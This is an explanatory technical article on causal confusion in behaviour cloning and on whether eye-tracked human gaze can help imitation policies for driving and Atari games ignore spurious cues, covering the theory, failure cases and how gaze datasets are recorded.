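# Using Human Gaze to Reduce Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning

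## How imitation learning picks up the wrong cause

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it, without a reward signal to score its attempts. These recordings, called demonstrations, pair what the demonstrator could see at each moment with what they did. Training on them produces a policy, a function that takes an observation, such as a camera image, and returns an action. Researchers have applied imitation learning to driving, video games and robot arms, largely because demonstrating a task is easier than writing a good reward function by hand.

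In imitation learning, a policy can learn to rely on something that was correlated with the demonstrator's actions but didn't cause them, and then fail when the correlation breaks. Researchers call this causal confusion, or sometimes causal misidentification. Several groups have tried to correct it by recording the demonstrator's gaze with an eye tracker and using it to steer the policy towards the parts of the image that mattered. Whether this can work depends on what exactly goes wrong when the policy learns.

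### Behaviour cloning and its shifted test

Behaviour cloning (BC) is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the observation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, a paper on one of the gaze methods, write the training objective as

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

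where the sum runs over N recorded pairs of observation oᵢ and action aᵢ. The term ℓ measures how far the policy's output is from the recorded action. It is usually cross-entropy for discrete actions such as joystick directions, and squared error for continuous ones such as a steering angle. Nothing in the formula refers to why the demonstrator acted.

Supervised learning works well when the test data resemble the training data, but a policy trained by imitation encounters different data when it runs. The expert's actions shaped the training observations. Once the policy runs by itself, its own actions determine what it sees next, and one bad turn can put the car somewhere the expert never was. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the standard bound, due to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. If the policy guesses the expert's action wrongly with probability ε at each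 state, and the task lasts H steps, the reward it loses relative to the expert can grow to roughly εH² (and never beyond H). In a 1,000-step task, a policy that errs once in ten thousand steps would lose a tenth of one step's reward on average if it recovered at once from every error. The bound allows a loss of 100 steps' worth of reward, because the policy may never recover from an error.

That bound holds whatever the reason for the mistakes. Causal confusion is an especially troublesome reason because the policy can make almost no mistakes on the recordings and then fail at what it appeared to have learned.

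### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the example that most later work repeats. Imagine two driving policies with identical networks. Policy A sees the windscreen and the dashboard. Policy B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the lamp is on.

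If the driver holds the brake for three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the brake lamp is already lit in every braking frame except the first. The rule "brake if the lamp is lit" therefore gets 29 of the 30 frames right without detecting the pedestrian in the road. It fails only on the first frame, when the driver decides to brake. When a policy that learned this rule drives alone, the lamp is off, so the policy doesn't brake and the lamp stays off.

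De Haan and colleagues describe the structure with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The observation at time t, written Xᵗ, consists of many factors, such as the pedestrian, the lamp and the sky. Only some of these have an arrow into the expert's action Aᵗ. The previous observation and action, written Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], affect all of them. The last action lit the lamp, and the last observation contained a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, who is still there and is the reason for braking again. The lamp and the next action therefore occur together in the recordings, although no arrow connects them. When the policy takes over, the last action is its own, so the lamp only shows what the policy just did.

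A spurious cue, such as the lamp, is a feature that the policy can observe and that predicts the action without causing it. Strictly speaking, the confounder in this graph is the shared history Zᵗ, but many of the gaze papers use "confounder" for the cue itself.

Causal theory has a notation for distinguishing cues that predict an action from cues that cause it. The conditional probability p(brake | lamp on) is the fraction of recorded frames with the lamp lit in which the driver brakes, and it is close to 1. p(brake | do(lamp on)) is the probability of braking when someone switches the lamp on and changes nothing else, and the driver then brakes no more often than before. In the causal graph, the do-operator removes the arrows into the variable being set, so the lamp no longer depends on what happened earlier.

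Banayeeanzade and colleagues use this to define a robust policy. With S for the factors that matter to the decision and T for all the others, they require

P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t)) = P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t′))

for every s, t and t′. Changing the irrelevant factors must leave the distribution of the policy's actions as it was. They point out that a policy which always outputs the same action passes this test too, so robustness in this sense is no guarantee of competence.

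### Planting a cue on purpose

To demonstrate the problem, de Haan and colleagues added a spurious cue, the expert's previous action, to standard tasks. In most control problems, the previous action is a good predictor of the next one. They used MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games: Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, where the observation is a list of numbers, they added the previous action at a position unknown to the learner. In the Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small symbol. The comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations, but random noise replaced the previous action in the number lists, and the game images were left unchanged. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not humans.

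Policies without the planted cue earned reward closer to the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Yet all of the policies had near-zero error on held-out expert data. In Pong, the policy with the cue had lower validation loss than the one without it but earned less reward when it played.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether statistics could identify the bad cue in recordings of MountainCar. They measured mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits about the expert's action, and the planted cue carried 0.654, more than the first of them. The usual next step is to measure how much each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. The causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the cue added 0.027, all so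 close to zero that the test identifies none of them as a cause. This happens because MountainCar is deterministic, so the previous state and action fully determine the current state. Many realistic tasks are at least partly deterministic, so passive recordings of observations and actions may not contain enough information to identify the true causes.

The problem seems to come from learning from fixed recordings. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a method in which the learner practises in the environment until its behaviour matches the expert's, did about equally well on Hopper with and without the cue, though it needed about 1,500 episodes of practice.

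To show that causal confusion also arises without an artificial cue, de Haan and colleagues cite driving results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which was not a study of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues trained policies by behaviour cloning on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. Each policy saw the front camera image and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions the plan also showed the car's own recent path. Wang and colleagues then tested the policies ten times in each of eight places not seen in training, and the game's AI took over whenever a car got stuck. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's actions on withheld data, so lower is better.

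| Overhead plan | Own past path shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned to direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Turned to direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
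| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows. The path made the policy better at predicting the expert but roughly twice as bad at driving, and the north-up version shows the same reversal. The spreads are wide, especially for collisions, but chance is unlikely to explain a reversal that appears in both versions. The cause is less certain. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to behaviour cloning overfitting to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues consider it strong evidence of causal confusion. The second reading seems right to the extent that a recent path reveals recent actions. Nobody altered the drawn path to see whether the car's actions followed it, which would have settled the question.

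Held-out accuracy cannot reveal that a policy has learned the wrong cause, because the held-out demonstrations come from the same expert, and in them the brake lamp still lights when the driver brakes. Relying on the lamp can lower the validation loss, so an engineer who picks the policy with the best validation score may be picking one that has this fault.

### Information the policy never had

A cloned policy can also fail because the demonstrator knew something that the recording left out. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline pricing. The experts who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events, and the dataset has neither. This is hidden information: it causes the action, and the policy cannot observe it. A spurious cue is the reverse, since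 the policy observes it and it causes nothing. (Shao and colleagues also allow for noise hidden from everyone, such as fluctuating operating costs that the experts don't know when they set the margin.)

Both faults produce a policy that imitates badly, but they need opposite fixes. Covering the dashboard fixes the brake-light policy, while the pricing policy needs more information, either from an extra column of data or from some way to infer the missing facts from past prices.

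### Measuring what a policy relies on

If validation loss can't show whether a policy relies on a cue, finding out requires another test. Most of the evidence on gaze comes from one of two such tests.

The first measure is the score a policy loses when the cue's relation to the action changes. In the planted-cue design, the printed symbol shows the demonstrator's previous action during training and the policy's own previous action during play. The retained score is the policy's score with the cue divided by its score without it. In the Atari results of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, plain behaviour cloning scored 8,645.8 in Qbert without the cue and 3,597.1 with it, so it retained about 42%. It retained 36% in DemonAttack and 99% in Freeway. Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, ran a similar test on 20 games and found an average loss of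 47.8% for behaviour cloning.

The Freeway figure is hard to interpret because the player, who guides a chicken across a road, wants to go up nearly all the time. A policy that just repeats its last action may therefore do fine. A high retained score can mean either that the policy ignores the cue or that relying on the cue did not hurt its performance.

The second test looks inside the decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the policy's output moves. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the saliency is

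S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with that patch blurred, and π here stands for the raw action scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Repeating this at every fifth pixel and filling in the gaps gives a saliency map, bright where blurring changes the decision. Blurring a ball in Pong, for example, makes its position uncertain. They preferred blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and colour that weren't in the game. Other methods exist, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four that all work by disturbing the image and watching the output.

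Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps in a case where they already knew what an agent relied on. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the frame that encoded a strong expert's most likely action, and trained agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents got random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, 48.4% picked the hint-reading agent as the more robust one after watching plain video, and 25.8% did after seeing the same video with saliency added. The scores did not reveal the reliance on hints because the hints stayed correct during play.

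Saliency can also miss a cause, so using both tests is better than using either alone. Blurring a patch that is already uniform changes nothing, so an unlit lamp on a dark dashboard could score near zero even for a policy that fails to brake because the lamp is unlit.

### Why anyone looked to the eyes

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the causes by intervention, which requires either an expert to query or trial runs with a reward. Banayeeanzade and colleagues object that querying an expert at every timestep would be impractical. They argue that gaze provides similar information without extra work, since demonstrators already use their eyes while performing the task.

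People see sharply only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so they have to point it at whatever they want to see in detail. The eyes therefore pause on one spot (a fixation) and then jump rapidly to the next (a saccade). Saran and Short cite studies showing that during a task people point the fovea at the right place at the right time to pick up what the task requires, which makes gaze a kind of feature selection that people perform without being asked. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian looks at the pedestrian. She has little reason to look at the brake lamp, which only indicates what her own foot is doing.

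Saran and Short also offer some evidence from agents trained on reward in six Atari games. They computed the agents' saliency maps by the blurring method and compared them with maps of human gaze, which were predicted by a model fitted to real eye-tracking data. For each game, human gaze matched the agent trained on that game better than it matched the other agents, as measured by a divergence score on which lower means closer. For Asterix the score was 1.72, against 3.13 for the nearest other game, but for Phoenix the two scores were nearly equal, at 3.55 and 3.59.

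Banayeeanzade and colleagues formalise the idea by assuming that gaze does not change when the spurious cues do: P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)), where g is the gaze. They admit that this is an idealisation and that even experts get distracted. Saran and Short make a related claim, that being looked at is a "sufficient (but not necessary)" condition for a feature to be important. "Sufficient" is too strong if people sometimes glance at something irrelevant, such as a billboard. The claim that looking is not necessary is better founded, because gaze reveals only overt attention, the kind that moves the eyes. People also attend covertly to things they remember or notice without looking at them. In Breakout, a high-scoring agent used more of the screen than the human gaze covered.

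## Which errors gaze data can correct

If a demonstrator's gaze does not react to spurious cues, then a policy that decides from the gaze alone can't react to them either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this and use it to motivate their training method, GABRIL. But the proof doesn't cover GABRIL itself, and the policy it does cover would be useless for driving. Which errors gaze can correct depends on where the misleading information is. It may be in a corner of the image, on the object the demonstrator is looking at, or in the change from one frame to the next. Sometimes the problem is instead that information is missing from the recording.

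### What GABRIL's proof requires

The proof splits the policy into two parts, π(o) = f(ψ(o)). The encoder ψ turns the image o into features, the numbers the network uses internally to represent it, and f turns the features into an action. Another function, φ, turns the features into a gaze map g = φ(ψ(o)), a grid of weights the size of the image, with high weights where the demonstrator looked.

Proposition 1 gives two conditions under which the policy is robust, meaning that changing the irrelevant factors from t to t′ doesn't affect how it acts (Definition 1). First, the change must not affect gaze (Assumption 1). Second, φ must be invertible, so that the features can be recovered from the gaze map.

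Because φ has an inverse, ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g), and the action is

π(o) = f(φ⁻¹(g)) = h(g)

which depends on the gaze map and nothing else. For any such function h,

P(h(g) | do(s, t)) = ∫ P(h(g) | g) p(g | do(s, t)) dg

= ∫ P(h(g) | g) p(g | do(s, t′)) dg

= P(h(g) | do(s, t′))

Assumption 1 justifies swapping t for t′ in the second line, and that completes the proof.

The invertible φ causes a problem. A driver waiting at a junction looks at the traffic light both while it is red and when it turns green. The two images have the same gaze map, so under the proposition they have the same features, and the policy must act the same way in both. It ignores the brake lamp on the dashboard, as intended, but it also ignores the colour of the traffic light.

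Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that φ will not be invertible in practice. An encoder that kept only what gaze reveals would be robust but would choose bad actions, so they want features that contain more than the gaze map does. Two sets of features can then share a gaze map and differ in whether they encode the brake lamp, so the proof no longer excludes a policy that uses the lamp. GABRIL trains the policy by behaviour cloning, with an added penalty when the network's activity does not match the gaze map. That penalty may not reach zero, because training trades it off against copying the actions. The practical method is therefore not guaranteed to make a policy ignore any particular cue, and evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

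Assumption 1 can fail too. The brake lamp is usually close to the speedometer, which drivers check regularly, so some of their gaze will land on or near the lamp. To limit distraction, Banayeeanzade and colleagues told their demonstrators to look only at the monitor, and they discarded episodes in which someone was distracted or performed poorly. This probably brings the recordings closer to satisfying the assumption. A cue that researchers add to the images after recording always satisfies it, because nobody could have looked at the cue, so a planted cue is an easier case than a real dashboard.

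### Cues near what the demonstrator looks at

Suppose that only two patches of the image ever change, one containing the traffic light and the other the brake lamp. For each patch the encoder outputs two numbers. For the traffic light these are (1, 0) when it is red and (0, 1) when it is green. GABRIL compares the gaze map with the average size of the numbers at each place, which here is 0.5 for both colours. (The real method also rescales the result.)

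The driver looked at the traffic light and never at the lamp, so the gaze map is high for the traffic light's patch and zero for the lamp's. The penalty pushes the lamp's numbers towards (0, 0), whether the lamp is on or off. It preserves the difference between red and green because both have the same average size. The policy now has to use the colour of the traffic light to predict when the driver brakes. Gaze corrects this error without anyone having to know in advance that the lamp was a problem.

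Suppose the car has a head-up display that projects the brake symbol onto the windscreen just beside the traffic light, in the same patch. The encoder can output (1, 0) when the symbol is lit and (0, 1) when it isn't. The average size is still 0.5, so the penalty is unchanged, and the choice between symbol and traffic light depends on the recorded actions. The symbol predicts those actions better because it is lit in nearly every braking frame, including the ones where the driver braked for a pedestrian. Gaze data can't correct this error because it shows where the driver looked but not which property of that place mattered.

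A cue can be quite far from the gaze point and still receive some weight. GABRIL spreads each gaze point into a blurred spot, partly to allow for eye-tracker error and partly because the fovea takes in more than a point. For driving images of 320 × 180 pixels, the spot has a standard deviation of 30 pixels. If the gaze holds still, the weight at distance d from the spot's centre is about exp(−d²/(2 × 30²)) of the peak. That is 61% at 30 pixels, 14% at 60 and about 1% at 90, which is half the height of the image. A narrower spot would exclude more cues but might miss the object the driver was looking at.

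In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues examined a driving policy trained without gaze data. When the simulated car stopped at a red light and then failed to restart, the policy's saliency map was brightest at the base of the traffic light, which never changes colour. From a distance, the base and the lamps above it may be only a few pixels apart, which could be too close for a gaze map to separate them.

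Another error they observed is harder to fix with gaze. The same policy sometimes stopped correctly at a red light, then set off when the opposing traffic moved, although the light was still red. Drivers have good reason to look at opposing traffic, especially when waiting to turn across it, so a gaze map would give those cars a high weight, and the policy could go on using their movement as its signal to start.

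### Copying the last action

Some causal confusion doesn't come from any particular part of the image. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so engineers often give the policy several recent frames. But policies with these extra frames have sometimes done worse than policies without them. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many of these failures to policies that infer the demonstrator's previous action from the frames and repeat it. They call this the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists two other names for it, the inertia problem and causal confusion.

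Wen and colleagues illustrate this error with a car at a red light. The driver brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then accelerates from then on. As with the brake lamp, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one step of the recording, but when it drives alone, the car stays at the light. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) measures this in simulation by counting a task as failed through inertia when the car has almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before time runs out. The same error can also keep a moving car from stopping. In an example from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a pedestrian appears in front of the car, and the copying policy brakes late or not at all.

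Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. To test for it, they cloned experts on six simulated robot tasks, giving each policy two time steps of observations. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the errors were 0.030 and 0.098. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

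Across the six tasks, the clones whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's also tended to earn the least reward, which favours copying as the explanation for that gap. Part of the gap could still arise because a cloned network tends to average out the random variation in an expert's actions, which also makes its own actions more predictable.

Gaze can't correct the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats the previous action, because the policy can infer that action from how the scene changes between frames. If the traffic light is larger in this frame than in the last one, the car was moving forward. Even if the gaze map sits exactly on the traffic light in both frames, the policy can still work out what the driver just did. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state as a limitation that GABRIL is not designed for this problem. The cue they plant in Atari games is also the previous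 action, but it is a symbol printed at a fixed place where players don't look, so gaze can help to remove it. Gaze would not remove the same information from the motion of the ball.

Other remedies work on the previous action directly. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's features, and they train the encoder to prevent this. The second network also gets the current action as an input, so the encoder has no reason to discard information that the two actions share. An engineer can also return to single-frame input, from which the policy can't infer the previous action, but then it can't infer speed either.

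A policy that uses a long history of observations does not necessarily have the copycat problem. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing random noise step by step. They varied the task, the amount of data, the architecture and the number of past observations, up to 80 in simulation. With half the usual amount of data, longer histories hurt performance at pushing a T-shaped block and at a task called "square", but not at a simple lifting task. With twice the usual amount, the drop on "square" was no longer statistically significant. They suspect overfitting to small datasets, and they write that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains such failures in diffusion policies. The size of the copycat problem in current robot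 policies is therefore uncertain.

### Lighting and other causes without a location

Biswas and colleagues justify supervising a policy with gaze by assuming that the pixels a driver looks at represent a variable that should affect the driving, such as the state of a traffic light. They point out that lighting can't be tied to any particular group of pixels.

If most of the braking demonstrations happened to take place at dusk, a policy may learn to brake when the image is dim. Drivers look at the traffic light at both noon and dusk, so their gaze does not depend on brightness and Assumption 1 is true. But the traffic light's own pixels are also dimmer at dusk, so the cue is present in the region drivers look at, and the gaze map doesn't indicate that brightness is irrelevant. A policy trained with gaze may still cope better with new lighting, perhaps because it uses less of the background.

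A driver may slow down because it is getting dark, but she doesn't look at the darkness, so a gaze map can't show that it affected her. Peripheral vision causes a similar but smaller problem, because a driver can keep track of a cyclist without looking straight at him. In either case, a method that suppresses everything with a low gaze weight could remove a real cause.

### Information the policy can't see

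Gaze is least useful when the demonstrator knew something that the policy's inputs leave out. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drone footage of motorways. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not its tail light, which the driver behind was using.

They reduce this to a model in which every variable is 0 or 1. Z is what the drone sees, L is the tail light, and U is a fair coin flip that sets L to Z or to its opposite. The driver earns a reward of 1 if she acts (X = 1) when Z and L are equal and doesn't act (X = 0) when they differ. She sees both Z and L and always chooses correctly, so her average reward is 1. In the recordings, however, she acts half the time whether Z is 0 or 1. A policy that clones her from Z alone learns to flip a coin, which matches the recorded probabilities perfectly but earns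 an average reward of only 0.5. More data won't help, and no other rule based on Z alone does better.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a condition under which imitation is possible, given a causal graph. The policy must be able to see a set of variables such that, once they are known, the only link between action and reward is the effect of the action itself. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect the reward, position and speed would be enough and plain cloning would work. When the condition fails, they show that imitation can still sometimes succeed by using the actual probabilities in the data.

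An eye tracker in the car would show the driver looking repeatedly at the back of the car in front. An engineer who saw this might realise that the drone footage was missing something and fit a forward camera. But a gaze map contains only positions and weights, not whether the tail light was on. The driver may look longer when the light comes on, so her gaze could give some indication of the light's state, but it isn't available when the policy drives alone. A model that predicts her gaze from the drone footage can't provide that indication either, because the footage doesn't show the tail light.

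The same applies to a glance outside the policy's camera view. If a driver checks her side mirror before changing lanes and the policy has only a forward camera, the glance is useful evidence that her decision depended on something in the mirror. But it doesn't show what she saw there, and the policy would need another camera to see the car in the mirror.

Gaze recordings can include glances outside the policy's view only if the equipment allows them. In the virtual-reality simulator of Biswas and colleagues, drivers could turn their heads freely, and the system stored each gaze point as a position in the simulated world before projecting it into the policy's three cameras. If a gaze point falls outside all three views, the driver may have relied on something the policy cannot see. When the demonstrator watches the same image that the policy receives, the recording cannot contain such glances,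 but the demonstrator also has no extra view to rely on.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with a two-armed robot. Operators control the robot while watching one of its three cameras at a time, and software transfers each gaze point to the other two views. When the transfer fails, for example because the point lies outside the other camera's image, the software substitutes a default map centred on the image. Averaged over five tasks, the transfer succeeded for 71.0% of right-wrist targets and 79.4% of left-wrist targets. For the rest, the default map hides that the camera may not have seen what the operator was looking at. Pani and colleagues keep the original gaze points, so an engineer could still find these cases.

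Some hidden information isn't visual. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of car horns and screeching tyres, which human drivers hear and a camera-only policy does not. A horn may make a driver look round, but the gaze data won't include the sound.

Without a new sensor, the best a policy can do is guess the hidden variable from what it has already seen. Shao and colleagues express this as

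π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, u_t) | h_t]

where h_t is the history of states and actions up to time t, s_t is the current state, u_t is what only the expert can see, and π_E is the expert's policy. The learner's target is the average of what the expert would do over the values of u_t that fit the history. Unfortunately, a long history is also what lets a policy recover and repeat the previous action, so fixing one fault can introduce the other.

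Hidden information can also create a spurious cue. In a simulated maze from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot can't observe its heading and gets a compass reading that the wind disturbs. Policies that use the compass learn to turn into walls when the wind changes direction. The causal methods leave the compass out and navigate by position, joint angles and velocities. If a human demonstrator could see the robot's heading and never looked at the compass, gaze might also help a policy drop the compass, although the policy still wouldn't know the heading.

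### Questions to answer before recording gaze

1. Does the policy respond to a spurious cue at all? Change the suspected cue in some recorded images, leave everything else alone, and see whether the action changes. If it doesn't, the policy is probably failing for another reason.
2. Is the cue in a known, fixed place? Covering part of a dashboard is much cheaper than buying an eye tracker. Gaze is worth more when there are many possible cues, or when nobody knows what they are.
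3. Does the demonstrator ever have a reason to look at the cue, or at something close to it? A short trial with a few people would show how much gaze lands there, and how wide the spots in the gaze map can be before they cover it.
4. Does a version of the policy that sees one frame perform better than a version that sees several? If so, test whether its past actions alone predict its next one better than the demonstrator's do.
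5. Can a person do the task using only what the policy receives, with no sound and no other view? If an expert fails under those conditions, the policy needs another sensor first.
6. Will the recording keep gaze that falls outside the policy's images? Software that discards those points, or moves them to the centre, removes the best warning that a view is missing.

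## Recording gaze and preparing it for training

To turn an eye tracker's stream of positions into gaze maps, researchers decide which positions to keep, which video frame each one belongs to and how widely to spread its weight. Any of these decisions can add a spurious cue to the map or leave out a real cause. The map also depends on whose gaze was recorded, because a person watching a video of someone else's driving may not look where the driver did.

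Most experiments on gaze-guided policies use recordings of people playing Atari games or driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two other datasets, DR(eye)VE and BDD-A, come from research on predicting where drivers look.

| Recording | Who looked | Were they also acting? | Speed | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-HEAD | 4 amateur players | Yes | Paused until a key press, or 20 frames a second with a key held | 20 games, 117 hours |
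| GABRIL, Atari | Human experts | Yes | 10–20 frames a second | 15 games, 1,160 minutes |
| GABRIL, CARLA | Human experts | Yes | Continuous | 200 drives, 71 minutes |
| DReyeVR | 7 licensed drivers | Yes, in virtual reality | Continuous | 17 routes, about 70 minutes |
| DR(eye)VE | 8 drivers | Yes, on real roads | Continuous | 74 drives, about 6 hours |
| BDD-A | 45 people with driving experience | No, they watched clips | Video playback | 1,232 clips, about 3.5 hours |

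### The game clock in Atari-HEAD

Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, and a person takes about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to what is on the screen. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Breakout in which the player should move the paddle left at once but does so 287 milliseconds later, so the recording pairs "left" with a frame 17 frames too late. Gaze can also lag behind the game. In the paper's Freeway example, the player is watching a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink one hits the chicken before the player's eyes can move to it.

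Zhang and colleagues therefore made the game pause at every frame until the player pressed a key. Players could hold a key down to run the game continuously at 20 frames a second. In Frostbite, a player spent 217 milliseconds and a single fixation on one simple frame, and 1,158 milliseconds and several eye movements on a complicated one. All the gaze during a pause belongs to one frame, so its gaze map can show several objects without using samples from neighboring frames.

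The pauses seem to have been rare. The dataset has 7,937,159 actions recorded over 117.07 hours, or 18.8 a second. This is close to the maximum of 20, so players probably held a key down most of the time. At 20 frames a second, a player takes five or six frames to react, so much of the data may still pair an action with a frame shown after the one that prompted it.

In 18 of the 20 games, the players' average score over 15 minutes beat the human averages from two previous studies, where people played at normal speed. In Breakout, they averaged 439.7, against about 31 in the earlier studies. But *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020), which uses the same data, describes the players as novices who knew the games. A strong reinforcement learning agent also beat their average in 8 of the 19 games where both have a score. Some of that gap arises because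 a 15-minute session at 20 frames a second covers at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play at normal speed.

### Why GABRIL's authors recorded new games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded their own Atari data because plain behaviour cloning scored poorly on Atari-HEAD in their preliminary experiments. They suggest that the demonstrators may have played suboptimally, but they give no scores. This is possible, given the games in which the learning agent did better. However, Zhang and colleagues found that cloning from Atari-HEAD scored higher than cloning from two earlier datasets. The poor results could also be due to the leftover timing mismatch or a difference between the recording and test speeds.

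For the new set, the demonstrators chose a comfortable speed between 10 and 20 frames a second. The game used a frame skip of four, which normally means that each action lasts four internal game frames. If so, the players saw 40 to 80 internal frames a second, which is around normal speed and much faster than Atari-HEAD. A reaction would still take roughly three to six displayed frames, so this recording has a timing mismatch too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues kept only play that beat the best reinforcement learning policies.

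### Driving in a simulator

GABRIL's driving data comes from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 44 tasks in CARLA. Banayeeanzade and colleagues picked the ten tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion and recorded 20 drives of each, averaging about 21 seconds. They kept only drives that finished the route without a collision. The driver sat 65 cm from a 23.8-inch monitor with the eye tracker mounted below it. The recordings contain a single front camera view, 60 degrees wide. Because the tasks were chosen for their risk of causal confusion, results from these drives may not carry over to ordinary driving.

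Biswas and colleagues used DReyeVR, a virtual-reality version of CARLA, in which drivers followed road signs to a destination. Seven people who had held a US driving licence for more than a year each drove one practice route and were due to drive four more. Three drivers stopped early with motion sickness and recording faults ruined four routes, which left 17 of the planned 28, each about four minutes long. Biswas and colleagues report no evidence of driving skill beyond the licence, so this set may contain more mistakes than GABRIL's, but also more variety in how people handle a junction.

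### Drivers on the road and viewers in the laboratory

*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes DR(eye)VE, for which eight people drove on real roads in eye-tracking glasses, by day and night and in different weather. The gaze was recorded from the person steering and braking, as a gaze-guided policy needs. But most of the driving was uneventful, with about one car per frame and hardly any pedestrians. The drivers mostly looked at the vanishing point, where the road meets the horizon, and often did not look at road signs, oncoming cars or people on the pavement. Palazzi and colleagues attribute this to peripheral vision, so a low gaze weight on an oncoming car doesn't mean the driver ignored it.

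BDD-A has busier scenes, but its viewers weren't driving. For *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017), Xia, Zhang and colleagues chose dashboard videos with braking in busy areas and cut each to run from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after it. They asked 45 people to imagine they were driving instructors and to press a key whenever they would have warned the student. At least four people watched each clip, and the researchers combined their gaze into one map. Because viewers can look at different hazards at the same moment, the map can cover several at once, which a single driver's gaze can't.

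To compare the two kinds of recording, Xia and colleagues also showed clips from DR(eye)VE to viewers in the laboratory. The viewers' maps covered more cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the drivers' maps. In 71% of 736 trials, online participants judged the viewers' map closer to where a good driver would look. But that judgment doesn't show why this particular driver braked. If she braked for a cyclist whom the viewers never noticed, their map would give the real cause no weight. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) shows a BDD-A map that misses an oncoming vehicle and argues that such maps may be inadequate for training in safety-critical situations.

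### From the tracker to a place in the image

To calibrate an eye tracker, a person looks at points in known positions, which the software uses to relate the eye's appearance to where it is pointing. Zhang and colleagues calibrated with 16 points at the start of each session and used the same 16 at the end to measure the error, which averaged 0.40 degrees of visual angle, or 0.56 cm on a screen 64.6 cm wide. This error matters little for a large object, but it may shift the recorded gaze from a ball or a missile to something beside it.

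Each gaze sample also has to match the right video frame. DR(eye)VE has two videos, one from the driver's eye-tracking glasses and one from a camera on the car's roof. In *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023) found them out of sync, usually by about seven frames but in a tenth of cases by more than 25, or about a second. In one example with a gap of nine frames, a car on the left in the driver's view is on the right in the roof camera's view. A gaze map made from those frames would mark the wrong side of the road and miss the car.

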